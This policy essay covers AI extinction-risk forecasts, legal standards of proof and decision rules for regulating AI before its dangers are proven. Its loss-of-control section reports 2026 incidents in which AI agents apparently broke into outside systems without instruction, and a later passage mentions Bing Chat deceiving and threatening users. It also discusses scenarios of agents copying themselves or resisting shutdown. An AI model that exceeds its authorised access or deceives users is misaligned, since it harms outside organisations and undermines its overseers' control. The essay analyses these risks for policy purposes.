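### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

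The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction through AI. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them, but no such theory exists for technological progress or the control of advanced AI. Forecasters must therefore rely on their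 own judgement, which people may reasonably trust if the forecaster has a good record. But a good record of predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. If the two predicted different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under the first rule, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough if both answered the same questions, and about a thousand if those questions also all concerned events with a probability below 1%. Even a thousand forecasts is far more than anyone could collect about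 catastrophes.

As evidence of disagreement, they cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to zero |

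The experts' upper figure and the superforecasters' lower figure differ by a factor of at least 100. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and had money at stake, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, though it's hard to say how large the effect is. They also argue that a scoring rule that heavily penalizes underestimates gives an uncertain forecaster a reason to report the top of their range. This is less convincing, because someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible should say about 0.5%, which is the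 average of the two and has the best expected score.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a very wide range can still inform a decision. Even the experts' lower figure of 0.25%, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is about 3 in 100,000 a year, which is above the floor in the old NSRA extract. The true risk would not be spread evenly, and may be much lower in the next few years. But officials may not need to choose between 0.25% and 12% if a decision depends only on whether the risk exceeds some very low level, though the tournament is almost no help if the decision depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

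A government that refuses to estimate a risk still acts as if it had an estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million a year and would prevent one in ten catastrophes that each cost £1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the annual chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are implicitly putting the chance below that, or doubting one of the other figures. Writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it.

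These replies show that rough probabilities can be useful, but they do not fully answer the objection, which is partly about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or academics making such forecasts. They object when a state uses them to impose burdens on people who have good reason to reject the forecasts, for example by restricting the release of open models. Officials could reasonably use a wide probability range to decide how much research to fund, but before taking something valuable away from identifiable people, they should have evidence that those people can examine.

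### How recent forecasts have scored

Short-term forecasts can at least be checked, and two prominent recent ones were badly wrong in opposite directions. In the trial with 153 novices, the AI group's completion rate was about a fifth of what experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. UK AISI underestimated AI models when it predicted that none released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy simulation.

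These two misses are not a fair sample, because surprises attract more attention than correct forecasts. But the questions should have been much easier than the chance of extinction by 2100, because they had clear outcomes, concerned the near future, and went to forecasters who included experts in the field. The errors also give officials no simple correction to apply, since someone who had learned from the biology trial to discount expert alarm would have been even more surprised by Zero Energy.

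### Pricing a scenario

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty begins before anyone assigns a probability. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like, how to detect it and how much harm it does, and needs to find out only how often it occurs. Analysts of frontier AI do not have a complete list of what could go wrong. They tend to fill the list with things that have already happened, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. Before 2020, for example, pandemic planners expected influenza.

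One proposal pairs scenario writers with insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks. The writers describe possible catastrophes in detail, including the causes and what might limit the damage. The underwriters then estimate each scenario's likelihood and losses. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the two teams repeat the process, using what each has learned from the other. Over time, the teams identify events that nobody had imagined before, though nobody has yet seen them happen.

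American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. Under a federal insurance programme, they have had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the time, the wind and the contaminated area, so each insurer can work out which customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period of length t is

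X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The total loss over a period t is the sum of the losses, Z, from each of the N(t) events in it. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the expected total is the rate × the length of the period × the average loss per event. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent disables a national hospital network once every 50 years on average, at a cost of £5 billion each time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such event is about 18% and the expected loss is £1 billion. An analyst who relied only on the historical record, which contains no such event, would estimate the loss at zero.

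Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently of each other. A vivid story can make an event feel likely, even though each added detail makes that exact event less likely, so the story's writer is probably not the best judge of its odds. They expect the process to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because a detailed scenario gives underwriters specific steps to doubt.

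However, the terrorism exercise supports only half of the proposal. Insurers have to assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate what it would cost them, but they do not have to estimate how likely the bomb is. Underwriters should be able to estimate what a hospital shutdown would cost, whether an AI agent or a criminal gang caused it, because hospitals have shut down before. But they would face the same difficulty as the forecasters whom Narayanan and Kapoor criticise in estimating the likelihood of an unprecedented AI catastrophe. The proposal is therefore most useful for AI scenarios with familiar consequences, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove the deeper uncertainty.

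### Loss of control after the 2026 incidents

In early 2026, loss of control was still a hypothesis. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, which summarises the main international survey, notes that regaining control could be costly or impossible. In March, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many experts took the possibility seriously and that UK AISI was researching it. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, and the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's own tests, happened after that.

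The survey lists capability, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for loss of control, and the incidents added most to the evidence about propensity. Earlier evidence came largely from laboratory studies, but in 2026 agents attacked real organisations, apparently without being told to. The Medicare breach is especially informative because that agent was doing ordinary research, not taking a hacking test.

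How often agents behave this way is still unclear. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic reviewed its transcripts and found no case comparable to the Australian one. The conditions were so different that neither result gives a rate for ordinary use.

The evidence about opportunity also became stronger, since agents reached outside systems in several ways and OpenAI took weeks to document the Medicare breach. It is now much harder than it was before 2026 to argue that developers would keep capable agents confined and notice quickly if one got out.

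The incidents showed that agents can break into systems, as tests had already suggested, but not that they can stay beyond human control. UK AISI's staff stopped their agents soon after the alert, and no agent appears to have prevented its operators from switching it off or kept pursuing a goal of its own after its task ended. The break-ins fit the part of the older theoretical argument about acquiring resources, but they provide little evidence for the later steps, in which the system resists correction and succeeds.

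Bayes' theorem helps explain why reasonable people drew such different conclusions. The incidents come close to proving that agents sometimes attack outsiders without instruction. They are much weaker evidence that humanity will permanently lose control of an AI system, because such break-ins would also be fairly likely in a world where people always regained control. Suppose the chance of seeing incidents like these is 90% if that second claim is true and 45% if it is false. Someone who thought the claim 2% likely beforehand should then raise their estimate to about 4%. These numbers are invented too, and someone who thought such incidents very unlikely in a controllable world should raise their estimate further. The incidents should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because several involved the same developer and they may share a cause in the way the agents were trained.

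It would be sensible for a national register to split loss of control into two scenarios. In the first, an AI agent that nobody has told to cause harm disrupts a public service before its operators stop it. Officials can now use real cases to assess how likely this is and data from other cyberattacks to estimate the damage. Under the rules in the old UK Covid-19 Inquiry extract, they might still leave it out because its consequences resemble those of an ordinary cyberattack. That would be a mistake if the two require different responses. They probably do, because the developer may be able to stop the agent, whereas officials can't expect a criminal gang to call off its own attack.

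The second scenario is permanent loss of control, for which the evidence remains indirect. An agent copying itself to computers its developer could not reach, or continuing to operate after a serious attempt to shut it down, would change this judgement far more than another break-in. The 2026 register came out two days before Hugging Face announced its intrusion, so it could not have taken the year's best-known incident into account. However, officials can now reassess a risk in the NSRA whenever the evidence changes, without waiting for a new edition.

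## How much proof the law asks for

An official who thinks an AI harm is likely enough to worry about must still ask whether the law lets the government act on that belief. Long before AI, courts had to decide when a chemical, a farm drug or a threatening man was dangerous enough for the state to step in, and how sure the state had to be. Three of their judgments cover most of the range of answers. None of them concerns AI, so they are useful only as comparisons.

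### Benzene and the significant risk

Benzene is a liquid found in motor fuel and solvents. By the mid-1970s, studies had linked high exposure to leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, then cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and that about 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene. It had very little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million and relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, OSHA presumed that no level was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

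The US Supreme Court rejected the new benzene limit. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that the workplace safety act allowed OSHA to regulate only significant risks. OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million was at least more likely than not to pose a significant health risk. It had not tried to, because it thought industry should prove that a safe level existed.

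Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant. He thought a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The agency decides where between those odds a risk becomes significant. It doesn't have to calculate an exact probability, reach anything like scientific certainty or wait for deaths, and it may make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support.

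OSHA might have won if it had relied on the industry's own figures. An industry witness calculated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. But OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and said it was impossible to quantify the benefits precisely.

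Under the "more likely than not" standard, an agency must be more than 50% sure that a significant risk exists, but the harm itself can be very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 60% chance that a type of AI model creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of disaster, and a 40% chance that it creates none. They can say that a significant risk is more likely than not. If they instead see a 30% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 and a 70% chance that there is none, the average risk is five times higher, but on a literal reading they fail the test. They might still pass by calculating the average risk and calling that significant, which Stevens's opinion does not clearly rule out.

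The opinion has less authority than its fame suggests. Only three of the nine justices signed the part that contains the "more likely than not" standard. Justice Powell joined most of the opinion but not that part, although he agreed that OSHA had failed to meet its burden of proof, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Justice Rehnquist agreed with the outcome for different reasons. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the others of ignoring the act's plain meaning. The ruling also interprets only one statute. Stevens himself noted that for some toxic substances Congress had made the opponents of a rule prove that the substance was safe. A legislature could likewise make the opponents of an AI rule prove that a model is safe.

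The requirement of a significant risk shaped later US government decisions. A brief by the US Department of Justice describes how the Secretary of Labor applied it to dust in cottonseed oil mills. The medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active, and all of them recommended medical checks for the workers. But the Secretary found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk which lower exposure limits would substantially reduce.

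Stevens did allow an agency to monitor a danger that it could not yet restrict. If OSHA had properly set the limit at 5 parts per million, for example, it could still have required monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would have shown whether OSHA's assumptions were right and, if they weren't, given it the evidence to lower the limit. An AI regulator could use the same argument to defend testing and reporting duties for models that it cannot yet prove are dangerous.

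### Pfizer and the hypothetical risk

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU law, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance on to people, making related medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved that this happened. Denmark had already banned one of the four, virginiamycin, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there. Denmark then supplied a study on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

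The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the judges did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious it would be, and that they said authorities need not wait for the harm to appear. But a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". There has to be some probability of harm, and an authority may not insist on zero risk, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

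Any real risk lies between conjecture and proof, and for these risks the court mostly laid down a procedure. The authority must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as time allows, from experts who are excellent, independent and transparent. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, because the scientists are not politically accountable. They may reject the scientists' advice, as the Council did, but their reasons must meet at least the same scientific standard. The judges also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

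Evaluations of AI models fit this procedure fairly well. A theoretical argument that advanced AI will seek power might count as conjecture if nobody had tested any part of it. An independent institute's report that agents attacked real organisations during its tests is harder to dismiss as conjecture, even though the tests leave much uncertain.

In a companion case brought by Alpharma, the court upheld the ban on a second antibiotic even though the committee had given no opinion on it. The Council already knew enough about the class of drugs it belonged to. An AI regulator could similarly argue that a new model belongs to a known type. It would have to show that the models are alike, which is difficult when even two versions of Claude Mythos Preview got different results on the same simulated attack.

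The court asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, a test that leaves politicians a lot of discretion. It did not find that the Council was right, or that it had to ban anything. The ban was an interim measure that the Council could reconsider after further research. The case was also about products that needed authorisation before anyone could sell them as feed additives, whereas a company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without asking for approval.

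### Osman and the duty to act

In *Osman v United Kingdom*, the Osman family argued that the British police had done too little to stop a man named Paget-Lewis before he shot members of the family. They said the police had missed several chances to act, for example by searching his home or having him detained under mental health law.

In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, decided in October 1998, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life sometimes obliges the authorities to protect people from crimes by others. The duty arises if the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, that such crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people. They breach it if they fail to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid the risk. Global Health Rights reproduces the passage.

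The family's claim that the police had breached this duty failed. The judges found no point before the shooting at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. They also doubted that the missed steps would have stopped the gunman, as an extract in Police Human Rights Resources' *Osman v. The United Kingdom* shows. The duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities, and the police must respect due process in carrying it out, according to the summary in the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Court Judgment in Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). An English judge, Lord Phillips, later said the test required "a very high degree of risk", as Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) records. He thought a much lower risk was enough when the authority's own planned action created the danger.

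Most AI risks would fail the Osman test as the court worded it. A pandemic that someone might start with a model's help threatens everybody rather than an identified victim, and it isn't immediate. If an AI agent breaks into a network while doing a research task, there may be no criminal act. The test might apply if a government learned that an attacker was using an agent to disable life-support machines at a particular hospital.

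The words "ought to have known" could matter more for AI than the rest of the test, because they mean a government cannot always excuse itself by saying that nobody read the warning. Osman would not have applied to the Medicare breach, which threatened data rather than lives, but a warning about a hospital could have gone to the same general inbox as OpenAI's email.

### From an alert to a restriction under the EU AI Act

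The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models range from an alert to a recall, and the Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order.

Under *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement, may alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for being classed as one with systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties. A reason to suspect is far less than proof. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely harm might qualify if it were severe enough. But a general fear about AI would not be enough, because the panel has to identify the provider and set out the facts and its reasons.

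The regulation that set up the panel (reproduced in Springlex, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, because an alert could have serious consequences for the company. The panel may therefore be slow to pass on early, uncertain signs that a single specialist would notice first.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may use its powers after informing the board on which the member states sit. It can also request information to check whether a company is complying with the Act, even without an alert or any suspicion of danger.

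The AI Office can also evaluate the model, on two grounds. The first is to test whether a company is complying, when the information the Office has received is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert (Article 92, ai-act-law.eu), so reasons other than an alert are allowed. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

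People often describe the last step as measures against a model that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* is more complicated. The Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's ordinary obligations;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level;
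- restricting the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The law requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only when the Commission asks a company to add safeguards. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can make that request, but not before it asks the company to withdraw the model. It would be strange if the lawmakers had intended this. A company would argue that a recall without such a concern was neither necessary nor appropriate, and judges who followed the Pfizer approach would want to see a scientific assessment. No court appears to have settled the point.

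Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Many cases could therefore end in negotiated commitments before anyone has to decide whether the evidence would have justified an order.

The powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that during that year providers already had to notify it of their most advanced models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the power that requires the least evidence, which is asking companies for information. It had sent several rounds of questions, including the ones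 to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and was still assessing the replies. There was no public sign that the scientific panel had issued an alert, that the AI Office had begun a formal evaluation under Article 92, or that the Commission had requested any measure under Article 93.

The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models also affects these powers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If that exclusion covers the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion, these powers would not apply to it, even with a complete record of the attack.

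### California after the SB 1047 veto

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. In his veto message he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had already told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and argue that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks.

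The same month, Newsom asked three scholars to help California develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California report on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill, but its broad view of evidence changed what "empirical" could reasonably mean. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

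They also found that the evidence had grown since the veto, and even since their own draft. Much of it came from the companies. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. These were forecasts and precautionary thresholds, not measurements of harm. That summer's trial with 153 novices found no large effect on laboratory work, but the results came out only after California had passed its new law.

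Newsom signed that law, SB 53, in September 2025. It contains several measures that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, including public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They had also favoured independent testing, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

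"Foreseeable" means the harm need not have happened yet, so the definition covers possible risks as well as present dangers. "Material" excludes trivial risks, but the act gives no probability for either word. The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exception is a version of the marginal-risk comparison that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, but a developer could not use it to dismiss a risk by pointing out that rival AI models give the same dangerous advice.

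The state doesn't have to prove a catastrophic risk before SB 53 applies. The act's definition of such a risk mainly determines what large developers must assess and write about. They must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. The act doesn't let California block or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. SB 53 is therefore *process regulation*, meaning rules that require disclosure, testing or reporting without limiting what anyone may build. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others called for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". SB 53 commits the state to rather little, which makes its low threshold easier to defend.

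### One test result under each standard

| Test | What must be shown | By whom | What the state may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | A significant risk is more likely than not | The agency | Set a binding limit |
| Pfizer | A real risk, supported by a scientific assessment, even if unproven | The public authority | Ban or restrict as a precaution |
| Osman | A real and immediate risk to identified people, which the state knew or ought to have known of | The people who say the state failed them | It *must* take reasonable steps to protect them |
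| AI Act, alert | Reason to suspect a concrete identifiable risk | The scientific panel | Use its powers to look into the matter |
| AI Act, request for information | No danger; a need to check compliance | The Commission | Demand documents and answers |
| AI Act, evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office | Test the model |
| AI Act, safeguards | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The Commission | Request measures to reduce the risk |
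| AI Act, restriction | That it is necessary and appropriate | The Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | No danger; the developer must assess foreseeable and material risks | The developer | Enforce disclosure and the developer's own plan |

UK AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network in all 12 runs would have very different effects under these tests. The EU's scientific panel could probably cite it as a reason to suspect a concrete risk. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to take it into account, because the law counts an autonomous cyberattack as one of three routes to catastrophe. A European authority that wanted to restrict the model could use the finding to argue that the risk isn't conjecture, but it would have to openly address the missing security team and the misconfigured router.

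An American agency bound by the Benzene test would need more. The 12 successes establish a capability, but the agency would also have to address the remaining steps between that capability and harm. It could make cautious assumptions about those steps, as long as it stated them and reputable scientists supported them. Under Osman, the finding would create no duty until the authorities knew, or should have known, whose life was in danger.

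## Ways to act before a danger is proven

A government may have the legal power to act on an AI risk even when acting would be unwise. A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis lets governments compare the mistake of acting too early with the mistake of acting too late. Much of the argument about acting early is about particular quantities in that rule.

### The decision threshold and the value of a test

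A measure is worth taking when

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of that loss the measure would avert, and C is what the measure costs. The decision threshold is the probability at which acting starts to pay, and it equals C ÷ (L × s).

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous ability in a new model would cause a loss of £50 billion, and a safety measure costing £5 billion would avert half of that loss. The threshold probability for acting is then 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

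In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, officials also put the probability of danger at 20% before they ran their test. If they do nothing, their expected loss is 20% of 50, which is 10. If they act, they lose 5 for certain and still have a 20% chance of losing another 25, so their expected loss is also 10. Without more information, they have no reason to prefer either choice.

The test in that example caught 60% of dangerous models and gave a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. It gives them a reason to choose:

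| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability of danger afterwards | Expected loss if they act | Expected loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16% | 75% | 23.75 | 37.5 |
| Negative | 84% | 9.5% | 7.4 | 4.8 |

They should act after a positive result and do nothing after a negative one. Their average loss is then 0.16 × 23.75 + 0.84 × 4.76, or 7.8. That is 2.2 less than without the test, so they should spend no more than 2.2 on it. A test that caught 90% of dangerous models would be worth 3.4, and a perfect test would be worth 4.

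The same test is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. If the measure costs only 1, the threshold falls to 4%. Even a negative result leaves the probability at 9.5%, so the officials should act whatever the result. If the measure costs 20, the threshold is 80%, and even a positive result isn't enough to justify it. Insisting on more testing before taking a very cheap precaution is therefore a mistake, and a government that has no power to act on a bad result gains little from testing.

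Delay also reduces the value of a test, as this example of the evidence dilemma shows. If the measure could avert only a quarter of the loss, instead of half, by the time the result arrives, the test would be worth 0.7. If the late measure would avert less than about 13% of the loss, waiting for the test would be worth nothing, because officials would not act even on a positive result.

### Irreversible losses and disputed probabilities

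A government that expects to learn more has an extra reason to prefer a choice it can undo over one it can't. When a developer wants to publish a model's weights, a delay can end at any time, but nobody can recall the copies after publication. If the safety measure in the example works only before publication, delaying the release for the test is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is less than 2.2.

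Regulation can also be difficult and costly to change once a government has chosen an approach, as Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality*. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. An official who considers the irreversible harms of AI but not the difficulty of reversing regulation will therefore act too readily.

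The rule also gives strange answers when the possible loss is enormous. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the slightest probability of it justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational even if God almost certainly doesn't exist, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. They add that with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk estimate would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, although nobody can show that the estimate is right. Winter and Bullock point out that the benefits of powerful AI may be just as hard to put a limit on, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If the possible loss and the possible benefit are both treated as infinite, the rule gives no answer.

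Under deep uncertainty, when officials can't agree on p, they could instead compare how much they would regret each mistake. In the first example, if they act and the danger isn't real, they have wasted 5. If they do nothing and it is real, they lose 50 when they could have lost 30, so their regret is 20. Acting limits their worst regret to 5, so by this method they should act. But the method ignores how unlikely the danger is, so it favors whoever imagines the biggest disaster.

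Finding measures that people with different risk estimates can all accept is usually easier than getting them to agree on an estimate. If their estimates range from 5% to 60%, a measure that is worthwhile at any probability above 4% is justified on all of them, while one that requires a probability above 20% is justified on only some. This helps explain why people who disagree about most other AI policy often support the same cheap measures.

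### Waiting for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him as one of a varied group of politicians, investors and academics who generally want compelling evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies.

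Early rules often misjudge the technology. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. Fears can also turn out to be exaggerated. In 2023, students used chatbots to identify pandemic pathogens. Judging by later trials, those chatbots gave novices little practical help, so a government that had restricted them for this reason would have gained little protection.

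However, waiting works only if the evidence arrives in time, and companies have little incentive to produce it quickly. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to them. Researchers could have learned a lot from such a report.

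A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the rule for runs of identical results in model testing, nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. A run of successes is even less reassuring for AI models, because each new model is in effect a different system.

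Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation by emphasising doubt. The comparison is a good reason to check who funds a sceptic, but it doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong. People who favour waiting can correctly reply that the break-ins of 2026 warned governments well before any catastrophe. Waiting is often reasonable for harms that start small and whose victims notice them, but it is a poor policy for a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where the first case could be catastrophic.

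### Precaution

The best reason for precaution is that some disasters would leave no survivors to learn from them. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that people can sometimes foresee a kind of disaster they have never recorded. In 1980, for example, geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt for the first time in over a century, although they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. But they could monitor the mountain and knew how volcanoes behave, whereas no comparable theory exists for advanced AI. Citing only the warnings that came true also makes such forecasts look more reliable than they are.

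The strictest form of precaution forbids anything that might threaten public safety until the person who wants to do it proves it harmless. Winter and Bullock object that this would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and that it ignores the harm regulation can do. They cite nuclear power as an example. They think heavy regulation kept out this clean source of energy, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people early. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer if authoritarian states kept developing AI.

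Someone who favours precaution can accept much of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Under the EU's version of precaution, regulators weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate, and the Pfizer judgment bars them from demanding zero risk. A temporary restriction on one kind of model would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on AI research. In the rule, C has to include the benefits people lose, and s has to reflect what rivals will do. Even then, the rule can favour precaution when the danger threatens a very large loss and the measure is narrow. The remaining dispute is whether the probability rests on anything better than conjecture.

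### Rules that make developers produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a limited understanding of AI can be a good reason to postpone *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, but is also a reason to adopt *process* regulation now. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Wrongly requiring a label creates some unnecessary paperwork for a company, whereas wrongly banning an ingredient takes a product away from people.

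They propose 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15. The United Kingdom and the United States each met only one, by having a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed laws on disclosure and incident reporting, so the count is out of date.

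These rules would also change companies' incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. A company that stays ignorant is then legally safer than one that investigates. If every developer had to record its risk assessments, and courts could compare developers' records, a careless company would stand out. Casper and colleagues call this a duty to due diligence. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined gave courts the power to make such comparisons.

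Governments can also stop companies from discouraging outside research. Researchers often have to get past a model's safeguards to measure how easily someone could misuse it. This can breach the developer's terms of service and expose the researchers to a ban or a lawsuit. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report problems responsibly. In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

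Developers may object that this is too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already publicly promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. The researchers accept that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they argue that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from such information.

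Their reply is convincing about openness but leaves a practical weakness. A report does little to prevent harm unless the officials who receive it can understand it and have the power to respond. Mengesha and colleagues similarly say that reporting duties presume a recipient able to find the source of a problem, contain it and repair the damage.

### Resilience and the capacity to regulate later

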